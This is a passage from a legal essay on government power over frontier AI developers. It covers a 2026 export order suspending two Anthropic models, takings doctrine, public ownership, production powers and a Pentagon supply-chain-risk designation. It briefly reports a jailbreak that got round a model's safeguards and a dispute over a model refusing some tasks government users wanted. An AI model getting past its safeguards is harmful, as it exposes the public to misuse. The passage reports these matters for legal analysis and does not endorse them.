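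The June 2026 order against Anthropic had few of these safeguards. It came in a confidential letter that did not say which military uses Anthropic's models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The essay also argues that a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer may not have received the technology, since he never sees the weights or the code. Export rules also exempt published software, and the separate law on economic sanctions exempts "informational materials", both for reasons connected with free speech. A company called Legion Legaltech has sued over the order, arguing among other things that the models' output is informational material. The government can reply that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, a point the export lawyer Loveless makes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5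 Suspension*.

The Cato Institute worries that a president could use such a power against a company whose model he considers "too woke". *Bernstein* makes the same point about discretion without any suggestion of bad faith: people who need an official's permission start to censor themselves, even if the official never abuses the power. (Anthropic's own claim that the government retaliated against it concerns the company's opinions, not its models' output.)

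Classifying AI research would be harder to defend than licensing models. Mark and Scher treat an order that stops a scientist from publishing as a classic prior restraint, which would need hard evidence to pass Stewart's test. In 1979 the government could point to bombs that had already destroyed two cities. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The cyberattacks of 2026 give the government more evidence, but a break-in at a software company is far less destructive than an atomic bomb, and the link between a paper on training methods and any particular attack would be hard to prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employs Scher and wants to halt the most advanced AI development, describes its version of the analysis, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), as a starting point.

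A secrecy law would also affect far more people than the Atomic Energy Act did in 1946, when most people who understood bomb design had worked for the government and agreed to keep quiet. AI researchers work for competing companies and for universities in many countries, and they have published their methods for decades. The government could bind its contractors to secrecy by agreement, and companies already keep their best methods to themselves for commercial reasons. To silence everyone else, the government would need an order against each person who made the same discovery. Warren's order against one magazine failed after a single programmer made the same discovery.

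## Compensation, seizure and public ownership

A developer that loses its free-speech argument can still claim compensation from the government. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and courts apply this rule to the states as well. The rule plainly applies when the government takes a farm to build a road. It is harder to apply when the government only forbids owners to use or sell their property.

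### Bans that cost the state nothing

In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, where making beer was legal. In 1881 the state banned the manufacture of alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. According to the agreed facts at Mugler's trial (reprinted by FindLaw), the brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else. A brewery in Lawrence fell in value from $50,000 to $5,000 or less. In *State v. Walruff* (1886), Judge David Brewer of the U.S. Circuit Court held that Kansas could not destroy a lawful business without paying for it.

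The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed a year later, in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Under Chief Justice Shaw's rule about gunpowder, a state owes nothing for stopping a harmful use. Justice Harlan extended that rule to a business that had been legal when its owner invested in it. The owner, Mugler, kept his building and could use it for any lawful purpose.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia's state entomologist had ordered Miller to cut down a large number of ornamental red cedars, though he was not at fault. Red cedars host cedar rust, a fungus that does them little harm but damages apple orchards. Miller could keep the timber and got $100 towards the cost of felling, but nothing for the lost value of the trees. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. It reasoned that the state had to choose which kind of property to save, and could choose the kind worth more to the public.

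### When regulation goes too far

The Court had already set a limit six years before the cedar case. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold some land but kept the coal underneath, and the buyer accepted the risk that mining might damage the surface. A 1921 Pennsylvania law forbade mining that would make houses sink. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the Court held that this law took the company's property. Justice Holmes accepted that government could hardly function if it paid for every loss of value caused by a law, but wrote that regulation is a taking if it "goes too far". Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a restriction that protects the public from danger is not a taking.

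Holmes did not say when a regulation goes too far, and in 1987 the Court upheld a very similar coal law. The Heritage Foundation's *Takings Clause* reports the criticism that the whole doctrine lacks a historical basis, because governments generally did not compensate owners for regulating their land when the Constitution was written.

*Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) set the test that courts still use in most cases. New York had refused to let Penn Central build a 53-storey office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark that the company owned. The Court considered how much the restriction cost the owner, how far it upset the expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested, and what kind of action the government had taken. FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* explains that a physical invasion counts more heavily against the government than a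 general programme that adjusts everyone's benefits and burdens. Penn Central lost because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer its building rights to other sites. Courts compare what the owner has lost with what he keeps, so owners try to define the affected property narrowly and governments try to define it broadly.

David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, intending to build houses. Two years later the state forbade any permanent habitable building there. A trial court found the lots worthless and awarded him more than $1.2 million. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must pay when a rule removes all economic use of land, however good the rule's purpose, unless the state's existing law of property and nuisance already forbade that use. Justice Scalia gave the example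 of a nuclear power station found to stand on an earthquake fault. The state could order its removal without paying, because the owner never had a right to run a reactor there.

Scalia also abandoned the old reliance on "noxious" uses, since a legislature can describe almost any restriction as either preventing a harm or providing a benefit. South Carolina's conduct supports him, because after losing the case the state bought the lots for about $1.5 million and sold them to a developer.

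The rule about total losses covers land. Scalia wrote that the owner of personal property (anything other than land and buildings) should know that new regulation "might even render his property economically worthless", at least if it is useful only for sale. He cited a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even by a dealer who had acquired his stock legally. An AI model fits Scalia's description fairly well, but his remark was not necessary to decide a case about land, so it does not bind later courts.

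### Secrets given to a regulator

Most of an AI model's value is information. The leading case on taking information is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides. It had to submit these studies to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell the pesticides. The agency could use the studies to assess competitors' products and publish some of the data. The Court held that a trade secret counts as property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats it as property.

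Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on the law in force when the company submitted each study. Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no right to expect it. From then until 1978 the law did guarantee secrecy, and breaking that guarantee would be a taking. After 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency would use the data. The Court said that submitting studies under those terms in return for permission to sell "can hardly be called a taking".

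The Court let the law stand even for the years when the government had promised secrecy, because Monsanto could go to arbitration and then sue for compensation. A legislature can therefore avoid paying most of this compensation by saying early what officials may do with the information they collect.

### Three orders to an AI developer

Suppose a company has spent $1 billion training a model and expects to earn $5 billion from it. Tests then show that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen.

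The government might order the company to retrain the model until it no longer has that ability. If this costs $50 million and the company can still sell the model for all other uses, a takings claim would almost certainly fail, because the loss is small compared with what the company keeps and the order resembles a requirement to fit a safety valve.

A ban on releasing the model would cost the company most of the $5 billion, although it might use the model in its own research. The company would probably get no compensation. Its position resembles Mugler's, and Scalia's remark about personal property counts against it. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines so that the miners would do more useful work, and the Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing for their lost profits. A short delay is even easier to defend. In 2002 the Court held that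 a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and the American AI Security Act would give reviewers at most 60 days.

The company's best reply is that such models were legal when it spent the $1 billion. But it could hardly claim that a restriction surprised it, because American politicians have discussed licensing AI since 2023. Justice Anthony Kennedy admitted in *Lucas* that this kind of reasoning tends to be circular, because what owners can reasonably expect depends on what courts let governments do.

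German law gives more weight to the investor's reliance. In its 2016 judgment on closing the nuclear plants, the Constitutional Court held that the state had not expropriated the operators, because it had acquired nothing. The court still required payment for some of the electricity that an earlier law had allowed them to generate, and for investments they made between the December 2010 extension of the plants' operating lives and its reversal a few months later. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. A German developer that trained a model in reliance on a specific official assurance might therefore recover some of its spending.

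The government would be most likely to owe money if it ordered the company to hand over a copy of the model's weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a scheme to keep raisin prices up that required growers to give the government 47% of their crop in one season and 30% in the next. The Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, even though it may regulate the same property until it is worthless. The government could not justify taking the raisins as a condition of letting growers sell the rest, because selling ordinary produce is not a benefit the government grants. The Court distinguished *Monsanto*, which concerned information about the hazards of a dangerous product.

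The government's use of the weights would probably determine which of these cases applied. If officials test the model for dangerous abilities and then delete their copy, the weights resemble Monsanto's safety studies. If they run the model for military operations or give it to another contractor, they have acquired something valuable for public use and should pay for it. A court might hesitate to call this a physical taking, because the company would still have its own copy, unlike a raisin grower whose crop is taken. But Monsanto also kept copies of its studies, and a trade secret is valuable because other people do not have it.

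The payment would normally be the market value at the time of the taking, which might be billions of dollars. The government probably could not lower the price by banning the model first, because courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own plan to acquire the property. The government may owe nothing in an emergency. In 1941 retreating American troops destroyed oil depots in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, and the owners got nothing for the depots. The same principle might apply to an order to delete a model that a foreign army was about to capture.

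### Disclosure laws as takings

In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Musser (2026) warns that the Fifth Amendment could obstruct many AI laws. AI developers depend heavily on trade secrets because copyright requires a human author, which a model's weights lack, and patent law does not cover abstract methods. Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection, yet legislators who cannot agree on how AI should behave often settle for requiring companies to publish information about their AI.

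In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the summary would reveal any trade secrets, and the company appealed. Musser expects that more detailed laws will eventually threaten real secrets. Only one court has struck down a whole statute for forcing companies to reveal trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court overturned a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

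The argument is sound, but it applies only to laws that make secrets public, which is narrower than the article's title suggests. An order to test a model, withhold it or report on it confidentially does not make secrets public. The Constitution forbids taking property without payment, so a law that lets developers claim payment should survive even if one of them wins. Musser recommends arbitration like the system in *Monsanto* for this reason, and the Supreme Court said in 2019 that judges should generally not block a law when the owner can sue for compensation instead.

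The law professor Amy Kapczynski goes further, arguing that older cases let the state require companies to disclose secrets as a condition of selling a product, whenever the information helps people understand the product. *Horne* makes this argument harder to defend for harmless goods. The argument is stronger for hazardous goods, but the Massachusetts law concerned cigarettes and still failed, so a product's danger does not by itself settle whether the state can require disclosure. Musser advises regulating what models do, where possible, instead of relying on public disclosure. This avoids the problem and would often protect the public better.

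### A private company with an atomic bomb

Compensation law treats a dangerous model as its developer's property, which the state may restrict or buy. Some people doubt that a private company should own such a model. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies, makes this case with a thought experiment.

Suppose that in mid-1945, as President Truman prepares to invade Japan with projected casualties in the millions, a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. Its head, J. Robert Oppenheimer, telephones Truman to say that two are ready, and Truman offers to buy both. Oppenheimer replies that the board will not allow their use against cities. The company could stage a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or supply a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near a population centre. The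 company will keep its own arsenal, whose kill switches it can turn off.

When Anthropic was resisting the government's demand for fuller military access to its models, a16z argued that if AI resembles a nuclear weapon, a view it attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then a few executives should not have better access to it than an elected government. Anyone who objects to government control has to say who else should have the power.

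This argument is convincing about the private arsenal, because voters cannot remove a company's board and cannot reliably tell whether it keeps its promises. The kill switch is less absurd than the essay makes it seem, because it is normal to keep a weapon's user from firing it alone. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks so that the troops who hold them cannot arm them without a code from a higher authority. The problem with McBombalds is that the company holds the code, while nobody holds a code that could block the company's own bombs.

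Unlike an atomic bomb, a frontier model has many ordinary uses, so the essay's argument supports public ownership, at most, for models whose dangerous abilities the developer cannot remove. A reader replying to the essay objects that it treats the technology's development as inevitable and so considers only who should control it. The government could also bar both the company and itself from building the most dangerous models.

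Public ownership would remove one check on the government. A private developer can refuse a request that it considers unlawful, and the public may hear of the refusal. Staff at a state laboratory would have to obey or resign, and secrecy rules could stop them from explaining why. The state would also be regulating itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted and licensed reactors. A law giving officials an AI model's weights should therefore also require someone outside the executive, such as a court, to approve particular uses in advance. The same requirement could apply to a company that kept the weights.

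### Public directors

After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in AI development, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposed a milder form of public control. The president would issue an order placing nonvoting directors, paid by the government, on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. The directors could read every internal document about AI development and would report on the risks to the president and then to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless they found continuing security concerns. The article calls this "a form of nationalization" that the Constitution permits and may even require. It argues that the government would not be taking property, because the companies would stay in private hands and officials would only be collecting intelligence.

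The magazine is probably right that this would not be a taking, as long as the directors kept what they learned secret. But appointing directors who own nothing and cannot vote is not nationalisation. The legal basis is also weak. The magazine argues that the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills does not apply because steel did not threaten the state's existence, but Truman had also claimed a wartime emergency. It then suggests that a president could ignore the Court in a true emergency, which would leave him under less control than the companies he was supposed to supervise.

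Congress could create public directors by statute without this difficulty. When it authorized Comsat, a private satellite company, in 1962, it let the president appoint three of the 15 directors. Part ownership does not necessarily bring the same oversight. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already awarded, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake like that gives taxpayers a share of any profits but does not give officials information about what the company is building.

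### Powers to buy and to command production

If a statute authorizes it, the government can force the sale of almost anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* notes that the Takings Clause covers intangible as well as tangible property. In the early 1980s the city of Oakland tried to take its football team, the Raiders, to stop it from moving to Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held in 1982 that state law let a city take intangible property, but a lower court later ruled that this seizure would interfere with interstate commerce, an obstacle the federal government would not face.

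The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fulfil them before other orders. The company is paid and keeps its property. The Act once let him requisition goods and plants too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The New Republic therefore overstates the Act when it says the president can use it to conscript any product with a military application. Federal rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it does not supply models without their usual safeguards.

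A little-used section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 gives the president a stronger power. If Congress has authorised the purchase of articles exclusively for the armed forces, and a company able to make them refuses the president's order, he may take over its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. Lawyers could dispute whether a data centre counts as a plant under this section. Federal law also lets the government use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can then sue for payment, but this helps little with models that companies protect by secrecy.

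Congress could pass a law that applies only to AI. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways under a wartime statute, and the government paid their owners a yearly rent, based on past profits, until it returned the lines in 1920. Buying a frontier developer outright would cost far more. Anthropic alone, at the valuation of nearly $2 trillion reported in autumn 2026, would cost roughly as much as two years of American military spending. The purchase would not include its researchers, who could resign and work for a competitor or move abroad.

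## Which part of government may act, and on what authority

Even when a government has the power to act, the official who wants to use that power may lack the authority to do so. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills because the steelworkers were about to strike and the army in Korea needed steel. Congress could have authorised the seizure, as it had authorised the takeover of the railways in the First World War, but it had not done so. In 1947 it had considered letting the government seize plants during labour disputes and had decided against it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that neither authorised the seizure.

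Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authority and the least when he acts against its wishes. Where Congress has been silent, he expected the president's power to depend more on events than on legal theory. A government lawyer who wants to restrict an AI model therefore first looks for a statute that authorizes the restriction.

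### Finding the power in a statute

A federal agency needs authority from Congress to restrict a product, however dangerous the product is. In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes because nicotine is a drug. It had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The Supreme Court accepted that the threat was serious but ruled against the agency, five to four, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The majority reasoned that the FDA's statute would have required it to ban so dangerous a product, whereas Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that Congress would not have delegated such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

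O'Connor's remark developed into the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six justices rejected a federal rule that would have pushed electricity companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction". Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee. Her argument is strong where technology changes quickly, since a Congress in the 1970s could not have named large language models in a law.

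In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs. It is therefore still uncertain how far the doctrine limits a president who cites national security.

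Courts also defer to agencies less than they used to. For forty years, they accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently.

A law can also be invalid because it is too vague. Congress must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy whose size Congress had largely left to officials. A law that let an agency block the release of AI models that pose an unreasonable danger to public safety would very probably pass too.

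### Hearings and threats

The government must normally notify people and hear their side before it acts against their property, but in an emergency it can act first and hear them afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and stopped the warehouse's business when the warehouse refused to hand them over. The Supreme Court held that the city did not need to hold a hearing first, because rotten food might poison people in the meantime. But the company could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would have to pay if the poultry turned out to be sound.

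Officials sometimes use threats instead of formal orders. Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association's lawsuit against her to proceed. The Court said she could criticise the group but could not use her power over insurers to punish it for its views.

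### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two models it had launched three days earlier. Mythos 5 was its most capable model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a public version that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

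Export rules are usually public and apply to everyone. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

Lutnick gave no reason, and later accounts conflict. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said it had watched a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. According to the longer text reprinted in Davison's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*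 (2026), the government offered only verbal evidence.

The podcast ChinaTalk said that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised the jailbreak with the administration the day before. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) also mentions reviewers at the National Security Agency. A senior official gave Fox Business a different explanation, that Anthropic had handled the vulnerabilities recklessly and lost the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

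The reason for the order matters because each possible reason would call for a different order. A rule about nationality is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal. Such a rule makes more sense if the worry was Chinese espionage, but this one was still very broad because it also shut out Canadian engineers in Anthropic's own offices. The department may have restricted foreigners only because export law gave it no power over Americans using the model in the United States.

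Two weeks later Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 under the ban (Mondaq, 2026). About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

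Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious use. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. No statute required a developer to make these commitments. The department obtained them, including those on future models, by lifting an order whose legality no court had tested.

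### Whether the law supported the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The section and the regulation both fit the order awkwardly. The section provides for controls on technologies that several departments have identified together, after the public has had a chance to comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, said the order had no interagency review and did not need one. The regulation may not require such a review, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the section. The regulation concerns particular countries, while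 the letter covered the whole world. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but says that a worldwide licence rule on this ground has no precedent.

The harder question for the government was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that it does, and also points out that the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a program's object code as an export to his country. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website, and companies had relied on them for years. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. The bill is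 weak evidence that the department lacked this power, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling answers comes closer to exporting it. The essay argues that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rules still exclude object code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to make a controlled item. That theory is more promising, but it would support limits on particular answers, whereas Lutnick restricted entire models.

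Before 2024, a court might have deferred to the department on what "export" means. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently and would probably give little weight to a reading that contradicted the department's own published opinions. The major questions doctrine would help a challenger less. Nobody had used export law this way before, and doing so cut off a product that very many people used. But Congress wrote the 2018 Act to control new technologies for national security, which makes it a much clearer basis for regulating AI than a law about importing goods is for imposing tariffs.

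A challenger would also have trouble getting the usual court review, because the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The challenger could mainly argue that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would lose, since courts give it wide discretion on national security. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. An order that only stopped Anthropic from sending the model's weights abroad would have been much easier to defend in court, because a file of weights can contain technology in the ordinary sense of the export rules.

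No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, also argued in its suit that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same tool again while its legality remains in doubt.

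The procedure was weak even for an emergency. The Chicago warehouse knew what the inspectors accused it of and could go to court to prove its poultry was sound. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not what danger Anthropic had to disprove. British and American officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and the think tank CEPA objects that the government then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. New evidence can justify such a quick reversal, but the government should then have told Anthropic what the evidence was.

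Other objections are more political than legal. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the letter contradicted the president's June executive order, which had ruled out mandatory licensing. But companies cannot enforce an executive order of that kind in court. The Cato Institute asks why the government restricted only Anthropic when other companies' models also had advanced hacking abilities.

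The answer depends on what the government is trying to control. Hoefer describes two possible standards: officials could restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence assumes the first. The second is easier to apply because officials do not have to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer notes that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But the second standard would cover nearly every frontier model, so a government using it would need a much better reason to single out one company. Hoefer's main complaint is that officials were choosing between these standards case by case, without publishing either.

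Officials can also restrict a model just by asking. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", but OpenAI had good reason to agree, since a competitor had just lost two products overnight. *Vullo* would do little to help a developer that received such a request. The Court was protecting the rifle association's opinions, and asking a developer to hold back a model because it can write attack software is not obviously an attempt to suppress anyone's views. The developer would also have no order to appeal against.

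### The government as a customer

A government that dislikes an AI model can also refuse to buy it. Refusing requires much less authority than a ban, since nobody has a right to a government contract. But the government may not use its contracts to punish opinions. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract in retaliation for his criticism of county officials.

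Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract worth up to $200 million, awarded in July 2025. The company did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to put it to "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The department had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and contractors could not use it in their work for the department.

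That last part makes the decision more than a refusal to buy. A parts supplier that preferred Claude had to stop using it on Pentagon work, even though it had no dispute with either side. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
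| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do to a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |

In California, Lin held that a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract differs from an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She granted a permanent injunction against that designation.

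The other statute has broader wording. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao in the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. As National Law Review explains, the majority considered the company's motive irrelevant. MeriTalk quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some tasks that government users wanted, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The court also let Hegseth cut ties completely instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately, and said that he could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because the need was urgent.

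On free speech, Katsas relied on the sequence of events, in the passage reprinted by Reason. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 its chief executive published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. This sequence is good evidence that the refusal caused the department to act. However, Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the same dispute, and Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

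Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the statute and did not reach the question of free speech. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, sabotage and malice, and concluded that it covered only hostile or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor would have to accept a secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. The majority's reading has some support in the text, because a person can "extract data" without malice, but it covers far too much. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that could cut off a customer for not paying, which would apparently also be a supply chain risk.

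The Pentagon had a real problem, since no army wants a weapons system that might refuse an order at a critical moment. It could have solved most of it by ending the contract and choosing another supplier. The court thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much, but ending it would not have stopped other companies from using Claude.

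On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question. Courts rarely grant such requests, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing because the full court has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors still have to follow the designation until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

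### Washington and the states

Federal law can displace, or preempt, the laws that states pass under their police power. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A state law is also preempted where it conflicts with a federal one.

The Supreme Court defined federal and state authority over nuclear power in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California had stopped the building of new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and two electricity companies sued. The Court held that only the federal government could regulate reactor safety, so a state could not refuse a reactor as unsafe, but that states kept their traditional control over whether they needed a power station and what it would cost. California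 said that its concern was economic, because a reactor with nowhere to put its waste might have to close. The Court accepted this and upheld the law.

This division is easy to exploit, because almost any safety risk also has a financial cost. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court also held that federal control of nuclear safety did not stop a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under state law to the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium. Congress could likewise reserve the licensing of AI models to a federal agency and leave liability to the states.

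For AI, however, Congress has passed no general safety law that could displace state laws. The administration has tried to restrain the states without one. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the response of Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, for the same reason that Truman lost. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order without a statute behind it only instructs the president's own staff.

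The task force can still ask judges to strike down state laws for burdening interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court upheld the law because it treated producers inside and outside California alike. A state law on AI that applied equally to every developer would have a good defence.

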